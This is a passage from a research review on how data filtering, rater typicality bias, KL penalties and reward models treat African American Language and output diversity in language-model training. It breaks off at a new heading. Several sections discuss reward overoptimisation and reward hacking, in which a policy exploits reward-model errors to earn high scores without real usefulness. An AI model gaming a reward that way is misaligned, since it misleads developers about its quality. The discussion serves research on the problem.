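In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched a dozen open training corpora for African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammatical rules that many Black Americans use. In AAL, for example, "he be driving" means that he drives habitually. They used a classifier that earlier researchers had built from tweets, and counted a document as AAL if the classifier rated AAL as the most likely variety.

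RedPajama-v2, a large pool of lightly filtered web pages, had the highest share, at 0.18%, give or take 0.09 points. C4, a corpus that Google built from Common Crawl, had 0.07%. The original RedPajama had 0.007%, and FineWeb-Edu had 0.0009%, or about one document in 110,000.

AAL makes up 0.03% of FineWeb, and its share of FineWeb-Edu, the filtered part of FineWeb, is about a thirtieth of that. This comparison is more informative than the one Deas and colleagues make between these figures and an estimate that about 10% of Americans speak AAL. The 10% estimate is an imperfect benchmark because AAL speakers often write in Mainstream English and many English pages come from outside the United States.

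These counts are only as good as the detector, which was often wrong. Three AAL speakers with training in linguistics or computational linguistics checked 1,054 texts from C4 that it had flagged:

| Detector's probability that the text is AAL | Share in which speakers found features of AAL |
|---|---|
| 50–60% | 44.7% |
| 60–70% | 36.3% |
| 70–80% | 36.7% |
| 80–90% | 30.9% |
| Above 90% | 23.0% |

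The speakers agreed with the detector 42% of the time, when agreement is weighted by the number of C4 documents in each band. They agreed least often where the detector's confidence was highest. Deas and colleagues suggest that it had responded to superficial signs such as abbreviations and rappers' names. For example, a list of artists that included Lil Wayne and Moneybagg Yo scored 0.80. The corpora may therefore contain even less AAL than the counts suggest, although the study did not measure how much AAL the detector missed.

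Much of the AAL that remains in C4 is also unlike everyday speech. Of the documents the detector flagged, 12% shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. Some short matches could be coincidences, but altered spellings would hide other matches. The speakers thought that 51% of the texts in which they did find features of AAL were unlikely to have been written by an AAL speaker. Most of those didn't seem to have a human author, and the others included social media posts by companies imitating AAL.

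### The word list and the quality filters

Google removed pages from C4 if they contained any word on a list of banned terms, many of them sexual. This rule is a useful comparison, although it does not measure typicality. Dodge, Sap and colleagues reported in 2021 that it removed AAL disproportionately. Deas and colleagues counted 447,032 documents flagged as AAL before the list was applied and 280,604 afterwards, a fall of 37%, while the whole corpus shrank by about 8%. The list also changed which kinds of AAL remained. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common AAL feature before the list was applied and much less common afterwards.

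Deas and colleagues then tested 16 automated filters, including language identifiers, toxicity classifiers and quality scorers. They took 235,490 documents from RedPajama-v2 that the detector rated at least 80% likely to be AAL, and the same number rated at least 80% likely to be Mainstream English. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAL documents lower scores on average. The paper's chart marks nine of the 16 differences as statistically significant.

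There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. In C4, speakers found AAL in fewer than a third of the texts that the detector rated above 80%, so many documents in the AAL group probably weren't AAL. The AAL documents were also about a third shorter on average. Lucy and colleagues found that every model-based filter they tested, except the perplexity score, gave longer pages higher scores.

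Three filters did the opposite. Deas and colleagues name two of them, both classifiers that use Wikipedia as their example of good text. This is surprising, because Wikipedia's editors write in Mainstream English. The subject of the documents may be the reason, since the Wikipedia classifier in *AboutMe* scored pages about music highly and many of the documents that the dialect detector flags are about hip hop. If so, the exceptions are weak evidence of how these filters treat the dialect.

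The 16 filters included one perplexity filter, which was trained on Wikipedia, as CCNet's was. Deas and colleagues do not discuss its result. They mention only two exceptions that rely on Wikipedia, which suggests that the perplexity filter was among the 13. This is weak evidence about perplexity filters in general.

### What a perplexity cutoff could do to a dialect

A perplexity filter might remove a page written in a dialect but keep a page with the same content in Mainstream English. A model's loss on a text, measured in nats, is the natural logarithm of the text's perplexity. Suppose that the loss is 0.56 nats higher on a page in AAL than on its Mainstream English equivalent, a measured gap discussed under "How reward models score dialect". The AAL page's perplexity is then e^0.56, or about 1.75, times as high. If the Mainstream page has a perplexity of 400, the AAL page has 700, and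 a cutoff of 600 removes only the AAL page.

The effect on a whole corpus depends on how much pages vary. Suppose that losses within each variety follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, which is an invented figure. Three filters would then have these effects:

| Filter | Mainstream English removed | AAL removed |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient upper limit on perplexity | 10% | 44% |
| Strict upper limit on perplexity | 33% | 75% |
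| Lower limit on perplexity | 50% | 13% |

The lower limit is there because Ankner and colleagues got their best results on the Pile by keeping the half with the highest perplexity. A filter like that would favour AAL. Developers choose which end of the range to cut, so a perplexity filter doesn't always remove more of a dialect that has a higher loss.

This is only an illustration, because the 0.56 figure comes from a different scoring model. Filters such as CCNet's use small models trained on Wikipedia, and the gap could be larger or smaller under those. Real AAL and Mainstream pages also differ in subject and length, which affect perplexity.

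### Whether keeping more would help

Filters may matter less than where the text comes from. In a second test, Deas and colleagues ran the 16 filters on transcripts of AAL conversations, hip hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven filters scored the conversations above the lyrics and tweets, but few such transcripts are available online. Even RedPajama-v2, with little filtering, was only 0.18% AAL by the detector's count, and a developer who turned off every later filter would not get much more. Filtering can still greatly reduce that small share, as the drop from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu shows.

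Filters also remove text that demeans AAL speakers. In the version of C4 made without the word list, the three speakers judged 48.1% of the AAL texts inappropriate for a model to produce, compared with 28.9% in the version made with it. The share they thought reinforced stereotypes was 40.7% without the list and 24.5% with it. These figures are rough, because the speakers agreed little more than chance about what was inappropriate and no more than chance about stereotypes. Still, a developer who dropped the word list would bring back a lot of text that many AAL speakers would not want a model to learn from.

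That benefit comes from the word list, and quality filters don't seem to provide it. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) tested seven filters on sentences and documents from Common Crawl that mention people listed in Wikidata, a public database. A classifier trained to recognise Wikipedia kept 85% of all the sentences but more than 90% of those that word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful. One trained on OpenWebText kept 55% of all the sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. By this measure, the quality filters made the remaining text slightly more harmful.

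Their results also show that different filters disadvantage different people. C4's word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men, partly because it removed many mentions of pornographic actors. The OpenWebText classifier removed 33% of mentions of Western women and 45% of mentions of Western men. These figures cover the people mentioned in the text, not the people who wrote it, so they don't show whether women's own writing is more likely to be kept.

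AAL speakers do not always want more AAL in the training text. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, surveyed 104 Black Americans and asked 228 to assess AAL that language models had written. Participants wanted to choose when a model uses AAL, and they tended to prefer Mainstream English as the default. These preferences concern what a model writes, though, and a model that always replies in Mainstream English still has to understand users who write in AAL.

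Improving models' understanding of AAL also carries risks. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) warns that models which understand AAL could help the police increase surveillance of minority groups. Deas and colleagues add that collecting more AAL without its speakers' consent could threaten their privacy. Lucy and colleagues similarly note that some website owners would rather developers did not train on their pages at all.

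Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and their training data and found few attempts to offset the effects of filtering on minorities. One exception was Dolma, whose developers checked their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English.

One possible remedy is to set a separate cutoff for each variety of English, as CCNet does for each language. In the invented example, the lenient filter would then remove 10% of AAL pages instead of 44%. But this would need a much better detector than the one Deas and colleagues used, which was wrong more often than right. Even with equal removal rates, the filter might not keep the best AAL pages. A model that has seen very little AAL may assign higher probability to AAL pages that are closer to Mainstream English, in which case the filter would keep the pages with the least AAL.

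## How raters' preference for familiar text enters the reward

After pretraining a model on the filtered text, developers train it further on people's comparisons of responses. People tend to like and believe wording that feels familiar, and a reward model trained on their choices can learn to score such wording higher. Zhang and colleagues use the term "typicality bias" for raters' tendency to prefer the more predictable of two equally correct responses.

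They argue that raters' preference for familiar text is a major cause of mode collapse, in which a trained model repeats a few answers where its base model gave many. In their example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee gives the same joke each time.

### The psychology of familiarity

Zhang and colleagues base their hypothesis on two lines of research. The first is about how repeated exposure affects liking. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), the psychologist Robert Zajonc reported that people rated nonsense words, Chinese-style characters and photographs of faces more favourably after seeing them more often. But a later meta-analysis by Matthew Montoya and colleagues (2017) found that liking for visual material rises with repetition at first and then falls.

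The second line of research concerns belief. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background (*Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, 1999). People judged the easy-to-read statements true slightly more often. In *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007), Christian Unkelbach first gave participants practice rounds in which the easy-to-read statements were mostly false, and they then judged the hard-to-read statements true more often. This suggests that people treat ease as a sign of truth because in their experience it usually has been, and that they can learn otherwise.

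These psychology experiments make typicality bias plausible, but the case for it depends on data from raters. None of the experiments involved comparing two paragraphs from a chatbot, and seeing a face 25 times differs from reading a sentence whose next word is easy to guess.

### The test on rated responses

Zhang and colleagues write the reward for response y to prompt x as a sum:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

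Here r_true is the response's true usefulness, log π_ref is its log-likelihood under the base model, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. The number α is the strength of the bias, so when α is zero, predictability adds nothing to the reward.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and fitted the Bradley-Terry formula to see whether the difference in average log-likelihood per token predicted which response got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07.

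A response that was one standard deviation more predictable than the other response in its pair had about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful. When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

They also checked four other preference datasets with five smaller base models. The preferred response was more likely in 52% to 62% of pairs. This evidence is weaker because these datasets have no separate correctness ratings, so the likelier responses may have been right more often. In one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 supplied the ratings instead of people.

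### Why training amplifies the preference

The next step is to work out what a model learns from such a reward. Developers maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For a single prompt, this quantity can be rearranged:

E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

where π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z,

and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities in π* add up to one. Z does not depend on the model in training. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible model is therefore π* itself. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) gives this short proof for models that generate images.

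So training multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β). Now put the biased reward into this formula. The term α log π_ref, divided by β and exponentiated, becomes π_ref raised to the power α/β, and the result is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

A positive α makes γ greater than one, so training sharpens the reference distribution. Suppose two answers are equally good and α equals β, so that γ is 2. If the base model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, the trained model gives them 69% and 31%, which are the original probabilities squared and rescaled to sum to one. If the base model gives them 90% and 10%, the trained model gives them 99% and 1%.

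A rarer answer can still overtake a common one if its lead in true usefulness exceeds (α + β) × log(p/q), where p and q are the reference probabilities of the common and the rare answer. In the 90/10 case with α and β both at 0.57, the rare answer would need a lead of 1.25 points to match the common one without typicality bias, enough to win 78% of comparisons among unbiased raters. With the bias, it needs 2.5 points, or 92% of comparisons. A response in a dialect that the base model predicts less well needs a larger lead for the same reason (see "How reward models score dialect").

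### How far the argument holds

The regression uses log-likelihood per token, while the derivation uses the log-likelihood of the whole response. This makes no difference for one-word answers but a large one for long responses. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the formula gives γ = 6.7, which turns a 60/40 split into 94/6. But if every response is 200 tokens long and the bonus depends on the average log-likelihood per token, α has to be divided by 200. Then γ is 1.03, and the split stays at about 60/40.

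The bias remains in the second case, though. Suppose the base model writes two equally good kinds of story equally often, and one kind is a standard deviation more predictable per token. Raters favour it by odds of 1.42 to 1. With β at 0.1, training raises these odds to the tenth power, or 33 to 1, so 97% of the stories would be the predictable kind. This assumes that the reward model copies the raters' preference exactly and that training reaches the optimum. The sharpening formula therefore describes long responses poorly, but a modest bias among raters could still become a large one in the model.

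Correctness ratings are also human judgements. If easy wording makes false claims seem true, the more predictable of two responses with equal correctness ratings may be the less accurate one, and the regression understates the problem. But the ratings are coarse, so two responses with the same rating can still differ in accuracy. If the more predictable one is usually a little more accurate, some of α is a justified reward for accuracy.

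The hardest objection to answer is that clarity could explain part of the preference. A response that is easy to follow is more helpful, and clear prose tends to be predictable. HelpSteer also has ratings for coherence and verbosity, but the regression does not include them, so α combines a preference for familiar text with a reasonable preference for good writing.

A small experiment shows how hard it is to separate predictability from quality. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tried to produce pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. They raised the sampling temperature of Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, to make unlikely words more frequent. They then read four pairs without knowing which story was which, and judged the ordinary story better and more creative every time. In one of the high-temperature stories, a character says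 that a river has not existed for centuries and then asks how it can be missing from a map. When they paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability, they preferred the more predictable one in two or three of the four pairs. Eight pairs and two readers can't settle much, but raters who choose the more predictable story may often be right.

The claim that models pick up raters' habits has firmer support. *BA-DPO* (2026) planted known biases in comparison data and trained models on that data with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The models picked up the planted bias in every setting tested, and they also picked up real annotators' preferences about length and formatting.

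### Where models lose their variety

Even if raters are biased, the bias may not be the main reason that trained models repeat themselves. Most developers first train the base model to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, and then train it on raters' comparisons. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from each stage of Tulu 3, an open model family. The score fell from 45.4 for the base model to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after DPO. More than two thirds of the loss came before any comparisons were used.

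Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, gave two model families 15 tasks such as picking a random digit, each introduced by 100 different phrases. The base models' choices varied a lot with the phrase. After supervised fine-tuning, the models made nearly the same choices whatever the phrase, and these matched the base model's choices after one particular phrase. Preference training then mostly concentrated probability on the options that were already common. Sharpening fits this effect of preference training, but not the larger change during supervised fine-tuning.

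Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, attribute the loss of variety to the example answers used in fine-tuning, which cover a narrower range of subjects and styles than the pretraining text. More fine-tuning examples led to less variety. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but after fine-tuning the order reversed, probably because a larger model can fit the narrow examples more closely. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that maximising average reward is enough to push a model towards a few outcomes, and that the KL penalty only resists this.

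Models don't always settle on the obvious answer, either. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Sampling More, Getting Less* that GPT-5.5 repeatedly named Valparaíso, Chile, when asked for a random city. Valparaíso is not the city people write about most. The sharpening formula is consistent with this result only if the base model already favoured Valparaíso in response to that request, because the reference probability is conditional on the prompt.

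Fine-tuning can also leave a model too varied. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured the ratio of the similarity between two model answers to the similarity between two human answers. A ratio above one means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below one means it is too varied. On survey questions, three of the four instruction-tuned models they started with had ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning on enough human answers brought both high and low ratios closer to one.

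Their mathematics explains why the error can go in either direction when a model learns from a limited sample. But Skobelev and colleagues note that collecting more comparisons for preference training does not remove a distortion built into the objective, such as typicality bias.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no retraining, which they call verbalized sampling. Instead of asking for one joke, the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities. They reason that a model that favors typical replies will give the most typical joke when asked for one, but will give something like the spread of jokes in the pretraining text when asked for a distribution.

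In creative writing, this raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of an ordinary prompt. The measure is based on how different the responses are in meaning, averaged over several models:

| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| A list of five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

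Most of the gain comes from asking for a list. Asking for probabilities as well adds something in these results, and human raters also found those outputs more varied than the plain lists. But a later paper, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), concludes that verbalized sampling performs about the same as a plain list, or worse. It tested both kinds of prompt on questions with a known set of valid answers, such as naming a country in North America. With 50 answers from GPT-4o, a request to list all the answers covered 90% of the valid ones, and adding probabilities reduced this to 84%. With a small Llama model, the figures were 89% and 90%. On open-ended questions, adding probabilities made coverage slightly worse for both models.

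The two studies measure different things, since Zhang and colleagues score how far apart responses are and Liu and colleagues count distinct answers, weighted by quality. Still, there is reason to doubt that the probabilities contribute much. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), GPT-4o's simulated coin tosses were far from fair when it produced one per request, but exactly balanced when it produced two in one reply. The model seems to build a list that looks right, which does not require access to the base model's distribution.

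Liu and colleagues found that answers requested in a list were worse on average than answers requested one at a time, and that quality fell further as the list went on. Springer and colleagues found that asking for several stories at once made them more varied, but still much less varied than the base model's.

### Language models as graders

Developers often replace human raters with language models, as in UltraFeedback, because models are cheaper. A model used as a judge could have its own typicality bias, favoring text to which it assigns high probability.

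Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, investigated why some LLM judges favour their own responses. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other response. The researchers took pairs of chatbot responses that people had already compared, calculated each response's perplexity under the judge, and sorted the pairs by the difference.

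Most of the judges preferred the response with lower perplexity, except for two older models, Dolly and StableLM. For four of the six open models in the main test, this preference was clearly stronger than among people. For four of the six, it was also about as strong when another model had written the response as when the judge had. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that judges favour their own writing because it is familiar to them. But they couldn't test this explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias, because OpenAI does not provide the figures needed to calculate perplexity under that model.

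Later studies have weakened this conclusion. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared only the responses that each judge found most predictable. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the bias should have disappeared. It nearly did on medical questions, with a ratio of 1.03 (1 means no bias), but the ratio on programming problems was 1.48. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four earlier studies and attributes 89.6% of the self-preference they measured to judges being unsure which response is better.

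Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether training makes language models prefer predictable text when they act as judges. They took versions of two open model families, from base model to finished chatbot, and had each version judge 200 pairs of stories from the other family, with length held fixed. Training lowered the surprisal per token of the models' own stories by 7% to 25%, as measured by a model from the other family. But when the models were asked which story was better, training did not raise any version's preference for the more predictable one by as much as one percentage point. With only ten prompts, the study cannot rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most in predictability.

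This suggests that the preference, where it exists, may already be in the base model. It doesn't contradict Wataoka and colleagues, who compared finished models with people and did not measure what training had added. Nik Khah and Bahreini also found the opposite failure. When asked which story was more creative, one partly trained judge chose a word-scrambled copy of a story over the original 87% of the time.

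### The case for staying near the reference

A stronger KL penalty reduces the sharpening that typicality bias causes, because γ = 1 + α/β moves closer to one as the penalty's weight β grows. It also keeps the model closer to whatever the reference already favours, which makes rare answers harder to learn.

The main argument for the penalty is that reward models are unreliable on unfamiliar text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the harder developers optimise, the less the new model's responses resemble the ones people compared. For instance, a reward model that has learned that longer answers usually win may keep rewarding length even when answers become too long for people to want to read. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same reason for the penalty. On this view, a low reference probability is evidence that the reward model's score may be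 unreliable, but it is little evidence of whether the response is good.

The classic experiment is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao and colleagues. They used one large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. Because the gold model could score everything, they could see when the smaller models' scores stopped meaning anything. The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curve for reinforcement learning is

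gold score = d × (a − b log d),

where a and b depend on the reward model. A little calculus puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1. The whole gain is gone by log d = a/b, where the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

This supports staying near the reference, but in the same experiment, a model trained with a KL penalty did not have a measurably higher gold score than a model trained without one that had moved equally far from the reference. The penalty apparently helped only by limiting that distance, which developers could also do by stopping training earlier.

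Newer work has extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a model can move with a given number of comparisons, a question the earlier work left open. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a KL penalty works if the reward model's huge errors are extremely rare, and that loosening the penalty can then bring real gains. If such errors are more common, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying close to the reference and being no more useful than before. In the reward models they measured, huge errors appeared to be extremely rare.

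The penalty's harm also depends on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a small model with a strong penalty and compared it with a method that rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training. On a meal-planning task, the penalty kept far more variety, and the model found a correct answer within eight attempts 82.5% of the time, against 79.7% with rehearsal. On a mathematical task, it did so 20.7% of the time with the penalty and 81.6% with rehearsal. The penalty protects variety when the reference model already produces many good solutions, but it hinders learning when good solutions are rare.

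This follows from the formula for π*. Suppose a verifier gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, so the reward is perfectly accurate and has no typicality bias. Training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(1/β). If the reference model gets a question right 1% of the time, training with β at 0.5 raises that to only 6.9%. The same arithmetic applies to opinions that few people hold, the subject of "How minority viewpoints fare when preferences are pooled".

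An alternative is to penalise uncertainty directly, since a response can be rare without being hard to score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the KL penalty controls how far a model moves and treats every direction alike. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, propose a reward model that gives a range of possible scores, from which training uses the cautious value

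−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

With β at 0.5, a response that certainly deserves one point counts for one point. A response that is equally likely to deserve zero or two has the same average but counts for only 0.34. A rare response loses nothing if the reward model's estimate of its score has no uncertainty.

It is hard to know when a reward model is uncertain. One common approach trains several reward models and lowers the score where they disagree. Hahami and colleagues show that this approximates their formula. In a summarisation test in *Mitigating Reward Hacking*, that approach had a win rate of 6%. The paper's own method, which ignores training updates that a small change in the reward model could reverse, had a win rate of 60%.

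## How reward models score dialect

The KL penalty and typicality bias both disadvantage less predictable replies. This could affect replies in AAL, which language models usually predict less accurately than Mainstream English. Two studies of reward models found that scores differ between the two varieties, but their results conflict on which variety scores higher.

### Chatbot replies translated by rule

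In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models with roughly 2 to 20 billion parameters. They started from RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse reply, and removed items containing code, which left 1,843. They then used two programs to translate the prompts and replies into African American Language (AAL). One applies ten grammatical rules, such as leaving out "is", and the other respells words to suggest pronunciation. AAL speakers had found each grammatical rule at least 91.4% accurate. Speakers rated the respelling program's output 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness.

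Mire and colleagues first checked whether the reward models still scored the better reply higher when the prompts and replies were all in African American Language (AAL). Accuracy fell in all 17 models, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and the fall was statistically significant in 12. Some errors concerned safety. When a user asked in Mainstream English for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model scored a refusal above the reply "1234", but it scored "1234" higher in the AAL version.

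This result shows that the models were worse at telling good replies from bad ones in the translated text. It doesn't show a preference for Mainstream English, because both replies were in AAL. Mire and colleagues suggest that a shortage of AAL in the training comparisons may partly explain the poorer performance. They ran a dialect detector on public data used to train 13 of the models. The average AAL score for each model's data was between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for human-written AAL.

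They then compared scores for the same reply in each variety. All 17 models scored the Mainstream version higher on average. The effect size, which is the average difference divided by a measure of its spread, ranged from 0.44 to 1.03. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

But the result changed on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly tweets in AAL with Mainstream translations. Six models scored the Mainstream versions higher, nine scored the AAL versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. The effects ranged from 0.34 in favour of Mainstream English to 0.65 in favour of AAL.

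### Why the two sets of pairs disagree

The translation programs sometimes produced text that nobody would write, such as "intuprite" for "interpret" and "manned" for "manage". In one item, the user asks for 45 divided by 9, and the correct reply became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5" because the program removed the "is" before the 5. One reward model scored this below the wrong answer, "22.5". That ranking is an error, but the correct answer had become hard to read in any dialect.

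Some of the penalty in the machine-made pairs is therefore probably for garbled text. It is hard to say how much, because the human-written pairs differ in other ways too. They are mostly tweets, not chatbot replies, and Mire and colleagues scored them with an empty prompt, unlike the data reward models learn from. Some of the Mainstream translations may also read less naturally than the original tweets.

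The same problem affects their test of whether reward models favour replies in the user's own dialect. All 17 models scored the Mainstream reply above the AAL reply, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85 after an AAL prompt and from 0.39 to 0.96 after a Mainstream prompt. The preference was slightly weaker after an AAL prompt in 13 models, so the user's dialect made only a small difference. Mire and colleagues conclude that reward models steer conversations towards Mainstream English. But the AAL replies came from the translation programs, so the models may have been favouring readable text.

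### The Dialect Tax

In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) looked for dialect gaps at each stage of building a language model. Most of the tests used 1,200 problems in programming, logic, mathematics and planning, each written in both AAL and Mainstream English.

The AAL versions were harder to predict for all nine base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with loss an average of 0.56 nats per token higher (range 0.47 to 0.66). One possible cause is that tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, tend to break AAL into more pieces. Elle tested this by giving instruction-tuned versions of the models the same problems split into single characters. The accuracy gap between the dialects widened in five models and narrowed in four, so how text is split at the time of use doesn't seem to be the main cause.

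Elle also compared gradients, which are the adjustments to a model's parameters that a text would produce in training. A cosine similarity of 1 means two gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Unrelated Mainstream problems had an average similarity of 0.57, compared with 0.35 for the AAL and Mainstream versions of the same problem. Deleting 15% of the characters in a Mainstream problem had about the same effect, with a similarity of 0.36 to the original.

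Elle concludes that AAL is harder for models to learn from than unrelated Mainstream text. The gradients don't quite show this, because harmless changes in a text's appearance also affect them. Writing a problem in alternating capitals lowered the similarity to 0.29, even though it made the text slightly more predictable per token. The result does suggest that training on a Mainstream text is a poor substitute for training on the same content in AAL.

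Accuracy also fell by 3.09 percentage points when the problems were written in AAL, compared with 0.04 to 1.23 points when Elle added character errors to the Mainstream text or translated it into other languages. The gap remains in recent models. GPT-5.5 solved 91.1% of the Mainstream problems and 88.0% of the AAL ones when it wrote out its reasoning.

For the reward models, Elle kept the correct answer fixed and changed only the dialect of the problem. Eight of the ten models gave significantly different scores to the two versions. Five of these scored the Mainstream version higher and three scored the AAL version higher. The direction also depended on the subject:

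| Subject | Average score for Mainstream version minus AAL version |
|---|---|
| Programming | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

These differences are small, with effect sizes of at most 0.25, and each of the ten models scored the Mainstream versions higher in some subjects and the AAL versions higher in others. Of two models from the same developer, the one built on a Llama base model scored the Mainstream versions 0.41 points higher, while the one built on the instruction-tuned version of that model scored the AAL versions 0.19 points higher.

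In a final test, Elle scored single tokens as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Tokens found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than tokens found only in the Mainstream texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". None of these is a sensible answer, so the test gives little evidence of how a reward model treats a whole reply in AAL, but it counts against the idea that reward models give lower scores to dialect words wherever they appear.

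### What the two studies support

Mire and colleagues changed the dialect of the reply, while Elle changed the dialect of the prompt. This matters because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference in score between two replies to the same prompt. The training data therefore don't determine how scores for different prompts should compare.

Raising the score of every reply to a prompt by the same amount also has no effect when developers use the reward model to train a language model. The differences Elle found between prompts may therefore have little effect on what a trained model writes. They would matter if a developer compared scores across prompts, for example by keeping only the highest-scoring conversations as training examples.

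Mire and colleagues' comparisons on RewardBench avoid this problem but depend on unnatural text. A better test would use replies that AAL speakers wrote to the same prompts.

The two studies give good evidence that reward models score the two varieties unequally, and that which one scores higher depends on the model, the subject and the kind of text. The human-written pairs are evidence against a uniform penalty for rarity. Most of them come from a set of 2,019 tweets that Elle also used. Elle found the AAL version less predictable in 92% of these pairs, with perplexity typically almost three times as high. Yet nine of the 17 reward models scored the AAL versions higher.

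The type of reward model may matter. Five of the 17 were trained with direct preference optimisation, and their score is the log-likelihood of a text under the trained model minus its log-likelihood under the reference model. A low likelihood under the reference model therefore doesn't by itself lower a text's score. Four of these five favoured AAL in the human-written pairs, and they included the three models with the strongest preference for it.

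### Low likelihood, prejudice or poor comprehension

A reward model could give an AAL reply a lower score for at least three reasons. It may score improbable text lower in general, it may have learned negative associations with AAL speakers, or it may have interpreted the reply incorrectly.

Under the likelihood explanation, raters would prefer a Mainstream reply to an equally good AAL reply in roughly 58% of comparisons if the Mainstream reply were 0.56 nats per token more predictable. This assumes that raters' typicality bias is as strong for dialect as Zhang and colleagues estimated for ordinary responses (α = 0.57). A reward model that copied the raters would learn the same preference.

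To tell the explanations apart, researchers could start with a Mainstream reply and have AAL speakers write an equivalent. They could then write another Mainstream version with unusual but correct wording, chosen so that it is as improbable as the AAL reply. To check comprehension, they could test whether the reward model still scores a correct AAL reply above an AAL reply with a factual error. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of scores, relative to the original Mainstream reply:

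| Explanation | Unusual Mainstream wording | AAL, where the model passes the comprehension test | AAL, where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low likelihood | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Social prejudice | Same | Lower | Lower |
| Poor comprehension | Same | Same | Lower |

More than one explanation could be true, and the sizes of the gaps would then show how much each contributes. The test would also need informal Mainstream replies, because raters may expect a chatbot to write formally.

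Neither study made this comparison, but some of Elle's results are relevant to it. Deleting 15% of the characters roughly doubled the perplexity of the problems, while rewriting them in AAL raised it by about 65%. But the deletions reduced accuracy much less than the rewriting did. Low likelihood alone therefore doesn't explain why models solve fewer problems in AAL. The models may misread some AAL grammar, or some of the rewritten problems may be less clear.

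### Covert prejudice in language models

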